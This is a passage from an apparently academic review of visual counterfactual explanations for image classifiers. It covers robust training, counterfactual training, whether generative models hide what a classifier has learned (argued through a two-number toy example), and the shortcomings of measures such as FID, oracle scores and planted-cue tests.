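Split the gradient of a classifier's output $f$ into a part along the manifold, $\nabla_{\text{on}} f$, and a part perpendicular to it, $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$. Now add a little random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The expected squared change in the output is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If only the perpendicular part of the noise remains, the expected squared change is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives

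$$\frac{\text{response to off-manifold noise}}{\text{response to all noise}} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

If a classifier hardly responds to off-manifold noise, its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold, and following it keeps the picture close to realistic images for at least a short distance. Srinivas and colleagues prove that being insensitive to off-manifold noise and having a gradient along the manifold are equivalent as the noise shrinks to zero.

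To explain how training produces this, they consider a simpler method that penalises large gradients. Its loss splits in the same way:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

All training photographs lie on the manifold, and the classifier has to respond to differences along it to tell the classes apart. Reducing the middle term therefore conflicts with accuracy, while reducing the last term does not, so training should shrink the off-manifold part first. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof.

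Their experiments fit it well. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at increasing strengths, and used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. As robust training got stronger, the response to off-manifold noise fell while the response to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. Past a certain point, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

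The gradients looked most meaningful at intermediate strengths of robustness training, where the networks were still accurate but ignored most off-manifold noise. Boreiko and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at five radii. A radius of 0.1 was too small for good counterfactuals, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and a radius of 1 brought more artefacts.

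Srinivas and colleagues measured how meaningful a gradient is by comparing it with the direction in which a diffusion model would make the image more likely. This gives a number where others had relied on visual impressions, but it uses a generator as the standard for what the classifier should have learned, so a classifier that relies on an unusual but real cue could score poorly.

Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier follow only the signal. To test this on real networks, they added a letter A to handwritten digits as a distractor. Compared with an ordinary network, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter relative to noise on the digit.

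But whether something is signal depends on the data. If the wolves in a collection usually stand in snow, the snow is part of the signal, and even a perfect classifier for that collection would respond to it. Srinivas and colleagues note that with many varied classes there may be no distractor, because backgrounds differ from class to class. This is consistent with the cages and the anglers. Robust training can remove invisible patterns, but it does not train the classifier to ignore a visible cue that predicts the label.

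### Using counterfactuals during training

RATIO produces readable counterfactuals as a by-product of robustness. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, make them part of the objective. During training, the computer repeatedly takes some of the training examples, picks a target class $t$ for each, and runs a gradient search for a counterfactual $x'$ against the current classifier. The training loss is then

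$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda_1\big[f_t(x') - f_t(x^{+})\big] + \lambda_2\,\ell\big(f(x_\epsilon),y\big) + \lambda_3\big[f_t(x')^2 + f_t(x^{+})^2\big],$$

where $x^{+}$ is a real example of the target class and $f_t$ is the classifier's raw score for that class.

The term with $\lambda_1$ lowers the score of the counterfactual and raises the score of the real example. The classifier thus learns to tell its own counterfactuals from real members of the class, much as a GAN's discriminator learns to detect generated images. The next search then has to find a counterfactual more like the real examples. Once the counterfactuals resemble the real examples, the lowering and raising cancel out.

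The $\lambda_2$ term is a form of adversarial training that needs no additional search. The search for $x'$ already produces slightly changed images. The method keeps $x_\epsilon$, the most altered of these in which no value has changed by more than $\epsilon$, and trains the classifier to give it the original label. The $\lambda_3$ term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. Four were synthetic, four were tables of personal, credit or housing data, and only one, MNIST, contained images, which were of handwritten digits. They compared small networks trained with the method to the same networks trained normally. The method reduced implausibility, measured as the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class, by 15.6% on average. The headline reduction of up to 90% comes from a synthetic dataset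 of points arranged in concentric circles, and from a second measure that compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples.

The results for images are weak. On the digits, the average distance fell by 6.4%. The second measure got 70% worse, but its standard error was 218 percentage points, too large to draw any conclusion from the change. The average distance also isn't a very good test for images, because a blurred, typical digit lies fairly close to all the others. Altmeyer and colleagues also show counterfactuals for one handwritten 0, which are recognisable as digits after counterfactual training but not after ordinary training.

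The method can also make a classifier less sensitive to chosen inputs. The search leaves those inputs unchanged during training, and the $\lambda_1$ term ignores any difference in them. For the digits, Altmeyer and colleagues protected the top five and bottom five rows of pixels, and the network's median sensitivity to those rows fell from 0.35 to 0.17. For a loan application, the protected input might be age, which the applicant can't change.

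With those rows protected, reaching the target class took changes 35% larger than in the ordinary network. Altmeyer and colleagues explain that small adversarial changes were enough to fool the ordinary network, so needing smaller changes was not an advantage. Robust accuracy rose considerably, and ordinary accuracy was largely unaffected except on one credit dataset. The search failed more often on some tabular datasets. For credit card defaults, the share of counterfactuals that reached the target class fell from 100% to 72%, though for digits it stayed at 100%. Training takes longer than usual, but early results suggest that using the method only in the second half of training also works.

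These results don't show that counterfactual training would work for photographs. The networks were small enough to train without graphics cards, and running a search for every training example would take far more computation on a large convolutional network. The evidence for photographs still comes from adversarial training and RATIO.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared three ways of producing the counterfactuals used in training. The best method searched the inputs directly and favoured examples that were typical of the target class according to the classifier itself. REVISE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, often brought smaller improvements and was more likely to make the classifier's later counterfactuals less plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues had expected this because counterfactuals from REVISE depend heavily on the autoencoder and so give the classifier little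 feedback about its own mistakes.

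## Does a generator hide what the classifier has learned?

Augustin and colleagues (2020) noted that every counterfactual method must limit how far the image may change, either in its pixels or in the latent codes of a generative model. They wanted a classifier that "directly learns what meaningful changes are", and wrote that they "do not want to impose that via a generative model". They therefore trained the classifier instead of adding a generator, and searched over pixels with a fixed limit on the total change.

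This states a goal and gives no argument for it. In their overview of related work, they cite six papers that use generators or restrict the allowed edits, including ExplainGAN, FIDO and Goyal and colleagues' region copying, but they identify no specific fault in any of them. The objection could mean several things, some much stronger than others.

### Three readings of the objection

A generator that researchers add after training does not stop the classifier from learning. The search changes a latent code or a picture but not the classifier's weights, so the classifier gives the same answers with or without the generator. A generator could interfere with learning only when researchers train the classifier on the generated images, as Altmeyer and colleagues did when they tried REVISE in counterfactual training.

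Another reading is that a generator removes the need for the classifier to learn, because developers have less reason to improve a classifier if the pictures look good regardless. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that using a surrogate, an additional model that learns what the data look like, shifts the task of learning realistic explanations away from the model under study. Altmeyer and colleagues' later work on counterfactual training concludes that researchers should hold models, not explanation methods, responsible for plausible explanations. This may be good advice to developers, but it doesn't identify anything wrong with the picture a user receives.

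The third reading is that a generator hides whether the classifier has learned which changes are meaningful. Augustin and colleagues never stated this, but it is the only reading on which the generator makes the explanation worse. Others have since made similar points. Altmeyer and colleagues note that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to adversarial ones. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about normal images, or an accident of the search.

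Written out as premises, the third reading goes like this:

1. Ordinary classifiers change their answers in response to pixel changes that people can't see.
2. A generator keeps such changes out of the search.
3. The search will therefore produce a meaningful change whether or not the classifier is more sensitive to meaningful changes than to invisible ones, so the picture is no evidence that it is.
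4. An explanation should show which changes the classifier is most sensitive to.

If all four claims are true, a counterfactual image made with a generator leaves out something an explanation should contain. The first is well established, since invisible changes reduced ordinary networks to 0% accuracy, but the others are less certain.

### Two classifiers with the same counterfactual

A small example shows what a generator can conceal. Suppose that an image consists of just two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2 = 0$ in every real image. The data manifold is then the horizontal axis. The first number could stand for a visible feature, such as the length of a muzzle, and the second for a faint noise pattern that no photograph contains. Two classifiers compute the scores

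$$s_A = x_1 + 10x_2 - 1, \qquad s_B = x_1 - 1,$$

and the answer changes to the target class when the score reaches zero. The original image is $(0, 0)$, where both scores are −1.

A perfect generator produces only real images, so $G(z) = (z, 0)$. On these images both scores equal $z - 1$, and both searches stop at $(1, 0)$. The user sees the same longer muzzle for both classifiers.

A free search looks for the nearest point where the score is zero. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, that point is

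$$x' = x - \frac{s(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Classifier A has $w = (1, 10)$ and $\|w\|^2 = 101$, which gives $x' = (1/101,\ 10/101)$. Classifier B has $w = (1, 0)$.

| Search | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| With the generator | (1, 0), length 1 | (1, 0), length 1 |
| Free | (0.0099, 0.099), length 0.0995 | (1, 0), length 1 |

Moving a tenth of the distance is enough to change A's classification, and almost all of that movement is noise. The generator's projection of the gradient removes the weight of 10, so the search cannot use it.

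Ordinary training doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight on $x_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is zero in every training image, so that weight keeps its random initial value. Adversarial training changes the weight because it moves the training images off the axis. With a radius of 0.25, the worst allowed change lowers A's score by $0.25\sqrt{101} \approx 2.5$ and B's by only 0.25. Reducing the weight on $x_2$ lowers A's training loss, so A gradually turns into B and, in this sense, learns which changes are meaningful.

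A generator that can draw two features still shows which of them a classifier uses. If we add a third number, $x_3$, for the amount of snow in the picture, and let real images vary in it, a classifier with the score $x_3 - 1$ would get a counterfactual with more snow, while B would still get a longer muzzle. But the generator can't show whether the classifier is far more sensitive to something that no real image contains.

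The third premise is therefore correct but narrow. The picture $(1, 0)$ is accurate about A, because A's output does change when the muzzle grows to that length. It would mislead only a user who concluded from it that A depends mainly on muzzles.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a definition that separates A from B. A counterfactual is faithful if it meets three conditions:

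- it lies on the data manifold;
- the realistic images close to it also get the new class;
- the change from the original points along the normal of the decision boundary, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest.

The third condition requires the cosine of the angle between the change and the normal to be close to 1 or −1. For B, a point slightly beyond $(1, 0)$ meets all three conditions, with a cosine of 1. For A, every change along the axis has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.1$, and the change found by the free search has a cosine of 1 but leaves the manifold. Classifier A has no faithful counterfactual under this definition, so a better explanation method couldn't find one.

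### Altmeyer and colleagues' test of surrogate models

Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple network on handwritten digits to over 90% accuracy, without any robust training, and turned a 9 into a 7 in three ways. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Schut and colleagues' method, which looks for confident predictions without using a surrogate, returned something like an adversarial example. The autoencoder search REVISE returned a much more plausible 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so we can't use validity to decide which one best explains the network.

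They therefore separate two properties. A counterfactual is plausible if it fits the real images of the target class, and faithful if it fits what the classifier has learned about that class. To measure the second, they treat the classifier's raw score $f_t$ for the target class as if it described a probability distribution over images:

$$p_\theta(x \mid t) \propto \exp\big(f_t(x)\big).$$

Sampling from this distribution starts with a random image and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the score, plus some random noise. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the target class.

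Their own method, ECCCo, needs no surrogate. It searches the inputs directly and minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x'),t\big) + \lambda_1 d(x,x') - \lambda_2 f_t(x') + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are Wachter and colleagues' definition. The third rewards a high raw score, which moves the counterfactual towards what the classifier treats as typical of the class. The last term penalises uncertainty through conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to find the labels the classifier can't rule out at a chosen error rate. The penalty grows when several labels remain. The result should be plausible if, and only if, the classifier has learned a realistic picture of the class.

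The clearest results come from tabular data on Californian house prices. Altmeyer and colleagues compared a group of ordinary networks with a group of joint energy models, which learn both to classify examples and to generate them. Each cell shows implausibility first, then unfaithfulness, and lower is better for both.

| Search | Ordinary networks | Joint energy models |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 1.13; 4.04 | 0.99; 1.71 |
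| REVISE | 0.58; 3.96 | 0.59; 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94; 3.69 | 0.69; 1.40 |
| ECCCo on fewer dimensions | 1.20; 3.88 | 0.60; 1.28 |

This resembles the example of A and B, but with real data. REVISE's counterfactuals are equally plausible for both kinds of model, so a user who saw only these could not tell that one kind had learned much more about realistic houses. ECCCo's counterfactuals are nearly three times as implausible for the ordinary networks as for the other kind.

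A search without a surrogate can still hide the difference between the models. Wachter and colleagues' search also uses no surrogate, yet the implausibility of its counterfactuals hardly differs between the models. The search stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so it reveals little about what the model treats as typical of the class, unlike RATIO's search.

The table also shows that a surrogate does not always make an explanation unfaithful. For the joint energy models, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo. When a model has learned what realistic examples look like, searching for plausible examples and searching for faithful ones can produce similar results.

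The evidence is much weaker for images. On handwritten digits with the simple network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.248 for REVISE and 0.247 for Wachter and colleagues' search. With LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, ECCCo and REVISE both scored 0.248. A 2% gap between ECCCo and REVISE on one network and none on the other is not strong evidence for images, although Altmeyer and colleagues report "strong empirical evidence" that ECCCo is the most faithful method.

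In an experiment on digits that is relevant to the second premise, Altmeyer and colleagues also ran ECCCo on only the directions in which the training images vary most. On the simple network, this restriction lowered implausibility from 0.420 to 0.306 and raised unfaithfulness from 0.243 to 0.246. They suggest vulnerable models may be especially sensitive to the small variations the restriction leaves out. The rise in unfaithfulness is tiny, but it is what one would expect if even a mild restriction makes the images more plausible by removing some of what the classifier responds to.

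The measure of faithfulness has two weaknesses. It favours ECCCo, because ECCCo directly raises the score that determines where the samples fall. It also treats a classifier as a description of images, although ordinary training does not train it to be one. Suppose that $x_2$ in the earlier example can range from −1 to 1. The samples for A then have an average $x_2$ of about 0.9, because A's score rises with the noise pattern. The samples for B are spread evenly over the range, because B's score does not depend on $x_2$. Almost none of B's samples are real images, even though B depends only on the visible feature.

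A classifier can evidently ignore noise without having learned that real images contain none. Altmeyer and colleagues' definition is therefore stricter than the third reading of the 2020 objection. Under that reading, a classifier only has to be more sensitive to meaningful changes than to invisible ones, a test B would pass easily.

### Does behaviour away from real images need explaining?

Chang and colleagues would reject the fourth premise because they consider a classifier's behaviour "ill-defined" on inputs unlike its training data. Classifiers A and B give the same score to every real image. If a user will classify only real images, the weight on $x_2$ makes no difference to the scores, and an explanation can reasonably leave it out.

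"Ill-defined" is too strong, though, because classifier A has a definite score of zero at $(0, 0.1)$. But no training image constrained the score there. This matters if the classifier will receive such inputs, and in practice cameras add noise, software compresses files, and attackers alter images on purpose.

Even modest noise would make the two classifiers behave differently. Both score an image with $x_1 = 0.5$ at −0.5. If a camera adds random noise to $x_2$ with a standard deviation of 0.05, A's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, so A's classification changes on about 16% of such photographs, while B's never changes. Someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs to know this, but would not learn it from the generator's picture.

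The disagreement is about what the user wants to know. A doctor who asks which visible sign would have changed a diagnosis needs to compare realistic X-rays, and Chang and colleagues are right that noise would not help. A hospital that asks whether the classifier depends on visible signs at all needs to look beyond realistic X-rays. The fourth premise holds for the hospital's question but not the doctor's.

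Robust training partly addresses Chang and colleagues' concern, because it trains the classifier on images slightly off the manifold and so constrains its behaviour there. But this constraint applies only within the training radius, and RATIO's largest counterfactual budgets far exceed that radius.

### What generators let through and what they add

The second premise is true of the perfect generator in the example, but real generators are less strict. DVCE, for instance, produced almost invisible changes when guided only by an ordinary classifier. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compares such methods with and without DVCE's cone projection, which uses the gradient of a robust classifier. It concludes that the projection is the critical factor in getting counterfactuals instead of adversarial examples.

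Without the cone, the diffusion model hides little, because the picture hardly changes and the user can see that something is wrong. The concealment begins when the method uses the borrowed robust classifier. In the two-number example, A's gradient points along $(1, 10)$, so a step of length 1 moves $x_1$ by only 0.10. If B serves as the robust classifier, its gradient lies 84° away, outside the 30° cone, so the method turns A's gradient 30° towards it. The step then moves $x_1$ by 0.58, nearly six times as far. If the generator then suppresses the movement in $x_2$, the user again sees a longer muzzle.

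A generator can also let through misleading changes that stay on the manifold. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that a search among realistic images may exploit a local irregularity in the classifier that doesn't represent its behaviour elsewhere. For instance, the search might find a particular shade of fur at which the classifier's prediction changes, although fur colour hardly affects its predictions in general. The user would then see a realistic, visible change and wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on fur colour. The paper's remedy is to require that the classifier respond strongly to the change, as well as that the change be plausible.

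Generators trained with class labels add a further problem, because they also learn from the labels what the target class looks like. In their 2022 DVCE paper, Augustin and colleagues warned that Khorram and Li's method might introduce a bias because it relies on a GAN trained with labels. Chowdhury and colleagues also suspect bias in that method, but attribute it to an encoder that isn't aligned with the classifier. If typical members of the target class in the example have $x_1 = 2$, a generator trained with labels might return $(2, 0)$ for both A and B, even though the output of each changes at $x_1 = 1$. The image would then exaggerate a visible change as well as hide an invisible one.

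### Training the generator with the classifier

Classifier-aware generators, such as StylEx from *Explaining in Style*, reproduce more of what a classifier uses than standard generators do. On retinal images, for example, StylEx generated the signs of disease that a standard GAN had left out. But those signs are present in real images, and the standard GAN had failed to learn them.

StylEx's classifier loss doesn't help reveal the difference between A and B. A perfect reconstruction gets the same score as the original, so the loss is zero for both and doesn't push the generator to produce an image with a different $x_2$. Training a generator with the classifier helps it include real details it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't reveal a sensitivity to patterns that no training image contains.

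An imperfect generator might use such a pattern. If a reconstruction made the muzzle 0.5 too short, raising $x_2$ by 0.05 would restore A's original score. The loss would then reward the faint pattern, though the GAN's discriminator might detect and penalise it. Even if the pattern remained, people would have trouble seeing it.

### Robust training imposes choices too

Retraining a classifier to remove its sensitivity to noise produces a different classifier, so the new counterfactual images don't show what the generator hid about the original. Searching for counterfactuals on the original classifier without the generator would have revealed that sensitivity with no retraining, although the result would look like noise.

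Robust training also relies on researchers to decide which changes are meaningful. Augustin and colleagues assume that the training radius is small enough that no real change of class occurs within it. Researchers have to judge whether that is true, and they also choose how to measure distance.

Suppose that $x_2$ represents a small lesion instead of noise, and that sick and healthy images lie 0.1 on either side of zero. With a radius of 0.25, the worst allowed change is larger than the lesion's whole signal, so training removes the weight on it. With a radius of 0.05, training would keep that weight. The classifier therefore ignores the lesion because of the radius the researchers chose, not because it discovered that the lesion is meaningless.

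RATIO's unrelated images are another such choice, and the classifier might have learned something different from another collection. RATIO improved robust accuracy less on house numbers than on CIFAR-10. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the unrelated images lacking the specific structure of house numbers, which makes them too easy to tell apart from the training data.

People choose the radius and the unrelated images, just as they choose a generator, but these two choices shape the classifier's weights and therefore every prediction it makes. If training removes the weight on the lesion, the classifier will miss lesions, and its counterfactuals will correctly leave them out. A generator added afterwards changes only the picture, so it can make a noise-sensitive classifier look sensible.

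Using a generator and training a robust classifier both impose a view of what is meaningful, but only robust training makes the classifier conform to that view. The 2020 objection is strongest when it concerns this difference. It is weakest as advice to someone who must explain a classifier already in use, because following it would mean replacing the classifier.

### The same argument for copied regions

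Goyal and colleagues' region copying has no generator, so the objection to a second trained model doesn't apply. But its edit rule can also hide what the classifier has learned. Suppose the photograph from the target class is $(1.5, 0)$, and the rule replaces either number in the original with the corresponding number from that photograph. Copying $x_2$ changes nothing because it is zero in both images. Copying $x_1$ gives $(1.5, 0)$, which changes both classifiers' answers, so the user sees the same copied muzzle for A and B.

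A real photograph from the target class may carry a trace of the noise pattern. If it has $x_2 = 0.15$, copying $x_2$ alone raises A's score from −1 to 0.5. The search may then choose that edit for A and will still choose the muzzle for B, so the two explanations differ. But a real copied cell contains both visible and invisible details, so the edit rule allows invisible changes along with visible ones. A user who sees a box around a beak will probably conclude that the beak's shape or colour mattered, when the classifier may have responded to a faint texture inside the box.

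An edit rule can also hide visible cues. Edits confined to a husky's outline, for example, can't add snow, so they can't show whether the classifier relies on it. Chang and colleagues' reply doesn't help here, because snow is common in real photographs and the classifier's behaviour on snowy images is well defined. In this respect, a narrow edit rule can hide more than a good generator that can change the whole picture.

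## How to test realism and faithfulness to the classifier

Generators and edit rules can both hide what a classifier relies on, so a convincing picture doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Most papers measure whether the classifier's answer changed, how much the picture changed and how real it looks. None of these measures directly tests whether the classifier responded to the visible change.

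### What the usual measures capture

Validity is the share of changed pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. With only two classes, papers often call it the flip rate. It is calculated directly from the predictions of the classifier under study, but invisible noise can raise it to 100%.

Pixel distance adds up the changes in pixel values, and perceptual distance (such as LPIPS) compares the two pictures through the features of a separate network. Sparsity measures how few visible properties changed. For faces, researchers often run a network that recognises 40 attributes, such as smiling or lipstick, on both pictures and count the differences. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* uses a continuous version. If $\Delta$ lists the change in each attribute, then

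$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)},$$

where the average leaves out the largest entry. Changing a single attribute gives 1, and changing all of them equally gives 0. The overall size of the change cancels out, so a negligible change can also score 1.

The standard measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance, the FID of the earlier comparisons. A separate network, usually Inception V3, turns every picture in two collections into a list of features. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the average features of the two collections and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ for their covariance matrices,

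$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\Big).$$

For a single feature with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the FID reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. If a method shifts that feature by a small amount $\delta$ in every picture, the FID between the original and changed pictures is only $\delta^2$, and it is zero if the method changes nothing.

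| Measure | Typical result for an adversarial example | What can produce a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Perfect | Any change that the classifier responds to, visible or not |
| Pixel distance | Nearly perfect | A mask that restores the original pixels |
| Perceptual distance | Very good | A generator that reconstructs the original accurately |
| Number of changed attributes | Very good | A generator that can vary one attribute at a time |
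| FID | Often very good | A good generator, or pixels that nobody changed |

Researchers don't always agree on what a measure captures. COUT, for example, tracks how the classifier's output changes between the original and the counterfactual. Sobieski and colleagues list it under sparsity, while *MaskDiME* lists it under "decision consistency".

### Good scores for pictures that explain nothing

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) tests the measures themselves. It compares Wachter and colleagues' search over raw pixels with a method built on an invertible network, which classifies an image and can also turn an edited code back into an image. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes plus the Euclidean distance. The last column gives the share of valid counterfactuals for which a second, separately trained classifier predicted the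 same class.

| Images and method | Distance | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixel search | 16.1 | 24.9 | 48.3% |
| Digits, invertible network | 99.2 | 37.9 | 91.9% |
| Faces, pixel search | 147.0 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| Faces, invertible network | 684.3 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

On digits, the pixel search had better distance and FID scores, although people would find it harder to recognise the target digit in its pictures. On faces, the more realistic pictures had the better FID, but the pixel search still had the better distance. The two methods explained different classifiers, so the table tests the measures but does not compare the methods fairly. Hvilshøj and colleagues also computed FID with a small network of their own, so these values cannot be compared with those in other papers.

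Other realism scores failed too. IM1 is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class, divided by that of an autoencoder trained on the original class. Lower is better, yet on faces IM1 was 0.98 for the pixel search and 1.03 for the invertible network. IM2, a related score, was better for an almost black picture than for a recognisable 8.

A common correction to FID, which *MaskDiME* uses, is to split the photographs at random into two halves, change one half with the method being tested, and compute FID between the results and the other half. This avoids comparing a picture with its own unchanged pixels. But two random halves of a collection resemble each other, so a method that changed nothing would still score very well.

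Augustin and colleagues used a stricter version in their 2022 work on DVCE. They divided the ImageNet classes into two sets, A and B, and changed pictures from A into related classes in B, and vice versa. They then used FID to compare each group of counterfactuals with training photographs from the set it was meant to join. Unchanged photographs score 41.5 on this test, while DVCE scored 17.6, so a method can no longer score well by leaving images unchanged. A generator that ignored the original and drew any good picture of the target class would still score well, so this FID needs to be paired with a measure of distance from the original.

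### Asking a second classifier

Because adversarial noise often fails on a second network, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the agreement rate in the table above, which they call the oracle score:

$$\text{Oracle} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[f(c) = o(c)\big].$$

Here $C$ is the set of counterfactuals, $f$ is the classifier under study and $o$ is the second classifier. They also train one classifier per label when images have several labels, and measure how much each prediction changes. Adding make-up to a face may reasonably change the prediction for lipstick, but it should hardly affect the prediction for smiling.

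The oracle score depends heavily on the second classifier. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of the same digit counterfactuals and trained a new second classifier to match, the score for the pixel search rose from 48.3% to 73.4%. On faces, the second classifier assigned the target class to 82.8% of the pixel search's pictures, so agreement between the two classifiers is not strong evidence that a picture shows that class.

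Testing a counterfactual on a second classifier can also conflict with faithfulness. Suppose the classifier under study recognises smiles by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, while the second classifier has learned to recognise actual smiles. A counterfactual that removes only the tag is faithful to the first classifier and exposes its fault exactly, but it fails the test because the second classifier's output stays the same.

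*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* avoids this by training the second classifier, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the first one's predictions. The second classifier should then also learn to use the tag. The paper reports the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the second classifier's prediction, which it calls the non-adversarial rate.

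This version still can't distinguish the two classifiers in the earlier two-number example, A with the score $x_1 + 10x_2 - 1$ and B with the score $x_1 - 1$. They give identical answers on real images, where $x_2 = 0$, so B would be a perfect imitation of A. The free search on A ends at $(0.0099, 0.099)$, where B's score is still −0.99, so the test rejects the picture as adversarial. It accepts a picture just beyond $(1, 0)$ whether the classifier under study is A or B. A high non-adversarial rate is therefore good evidence that a change matters to classifiers that give the same answers on real images, but it doesn't show whether the classifier under study is far more sensitive to something else.

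### Planting a known cue

Faithfulness is hard to check because researchers rarely know what a classifier relies on. One solution is to build a dataset in which they control the cue that predicts the label. FakeMNIST, which Hvilshøj and colleagues used, consists of handwritten digits with random labels. A row of ten pixels in the top-left corner encodes the label, so a classifier that does well on new images must rely on those pixels, and a good counterfactual should leave the digit unchanged.

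The invertible network's counterfactuals did this almost perfectly. All of them changed the classifier's answer, while the predictions of a classifier for the original digits hardly changed. The pixel search succeeded on 68.1% of the pictures and also altered the digits. Hvilshøj and colleagues count those alterations as errors, but an ordinary network may respond to noise in the digit even though the digit predicts nothing, in which case the alterations would be faithful to the network. With a planted cue, we know what predicts the label, but the classifier may also be sensitive to other features.

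*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* plants cues in more realistic settings. In a dataset of faces, a copyright tag in the bottom-right corner tends to appear with smiles. In a second dataset, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background is usually about as bright as the square. In a third, made up of tissue samples, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

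The paper compares three earlier diffusion methods with its own, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). All results below are for ResNet-18 classifiers. Each cell gives the share of pictures that changed the classifier's answer, followed by the share of those that the imitation confirmed.

| Planted cue | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary smiles) | 99.0%; 98.0% | 100%; 91.0% | 100%; 78.0% | 81.0%; 92.6% |
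| Copyright tag | 34.0%; 55.9% | 88.5%; 12.4% | 57.5%; 14.8% | 94.0%; 100% |
| Background brightness | 3.4%; 100% | 31.9%; 28.4% | 24.0%; 36.7% | 100%; 96.1% |
| Hospital | 56.5%; 29.2% | 93.0%; 44.6% | 77.5%; 60.0% | 53.0%; 100% |

All four methods look good on ordinary smiles, the benchmark most papers use. With the copyright tag, DiME still changed the classifier's answer 88.5% of the time, but the imitation confirmed only about an eighth of those changes, or about 11% of all the pictures. Sparsity scores hid the problem with the squares, where ACE scored 99.5 out of 100 but changed the classifier's answer for only 3.4% of the pictures.

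For the squares, the paper also checks whether the counterfactuals reveal the shortcut. It divides the rate at which they change the background by the rate at which the background dominates the classifier's decision:

$$\text{dominant rate} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

The result was 0% for DiME, 7.4% for FastDiME, 36.7% for ACE and 103.9% for SCE. None of DiME's successful pictures therefore showed that the classifier used the background. The paper treats higher values as better, but a faithful method should score 100%, and a method that always changed the background, whatever the classifier used, would score at least 100%.

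The non-adversarial rate probably favours SCE, because both rely on an imitation of the classifier. SCE trains a smoother imitation to keep the search from exploiting small irregularities in the classifier, then follows the imitation's gradient until the original classifier's answer changes. The rate is the share of these changes that another imitation confirms. Even so, the result was weaker on a vision transformer with the copyright tag, where SCE changed the answer for 66.5% of the pictures and the second imitation confirmed 63.9% of those.

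Removing parts of SCE on the squares shows what the diffusion model contributes. Without it, the success rate fell from 100% to 48.5% and the confirmed share from 96.1% to 41.4%. With the diffusion model but without the smoothing, only 2% of the searches succeeded. The diffusion model filtered out many adversarial solutions, but it couldn't find the background shortcut on its own.

A last measure in the paper, called gain, tests whether the pictures help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the planted cue reviews the counterfactuals, and the classifier trains again with the user's corrections. Gain is the fraction of the original errors that disappear:

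$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}.$$

Retraining on SCE's pictures removed 93.4% of the errors on the squares and 69.6% with the copyright tag. It removed only 22.0% on the tissue samples, even though the imitation had confirmed every successful picture there. For DiME the three figures were 9.3%, 3.0% and −3.8%, so retraining made the classifier slightly worse on the tissue samples. Like ExplainGAN's substitutability score, gain measures how useful the pictures are as training data, not how faithful they are.

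A method's result on a planted-cue test also depends on the set-up. Bender and Morik repeated the test with squares on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, whereas the earlier paper had adapted a pretrained one. SCE's images changed the predictions of both the classifier and its imitation in 36.0% of cases, compared with about 96% before, though SCE was still the best of the methods they tested on that network.

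### Keeping the generator and changing the classifier

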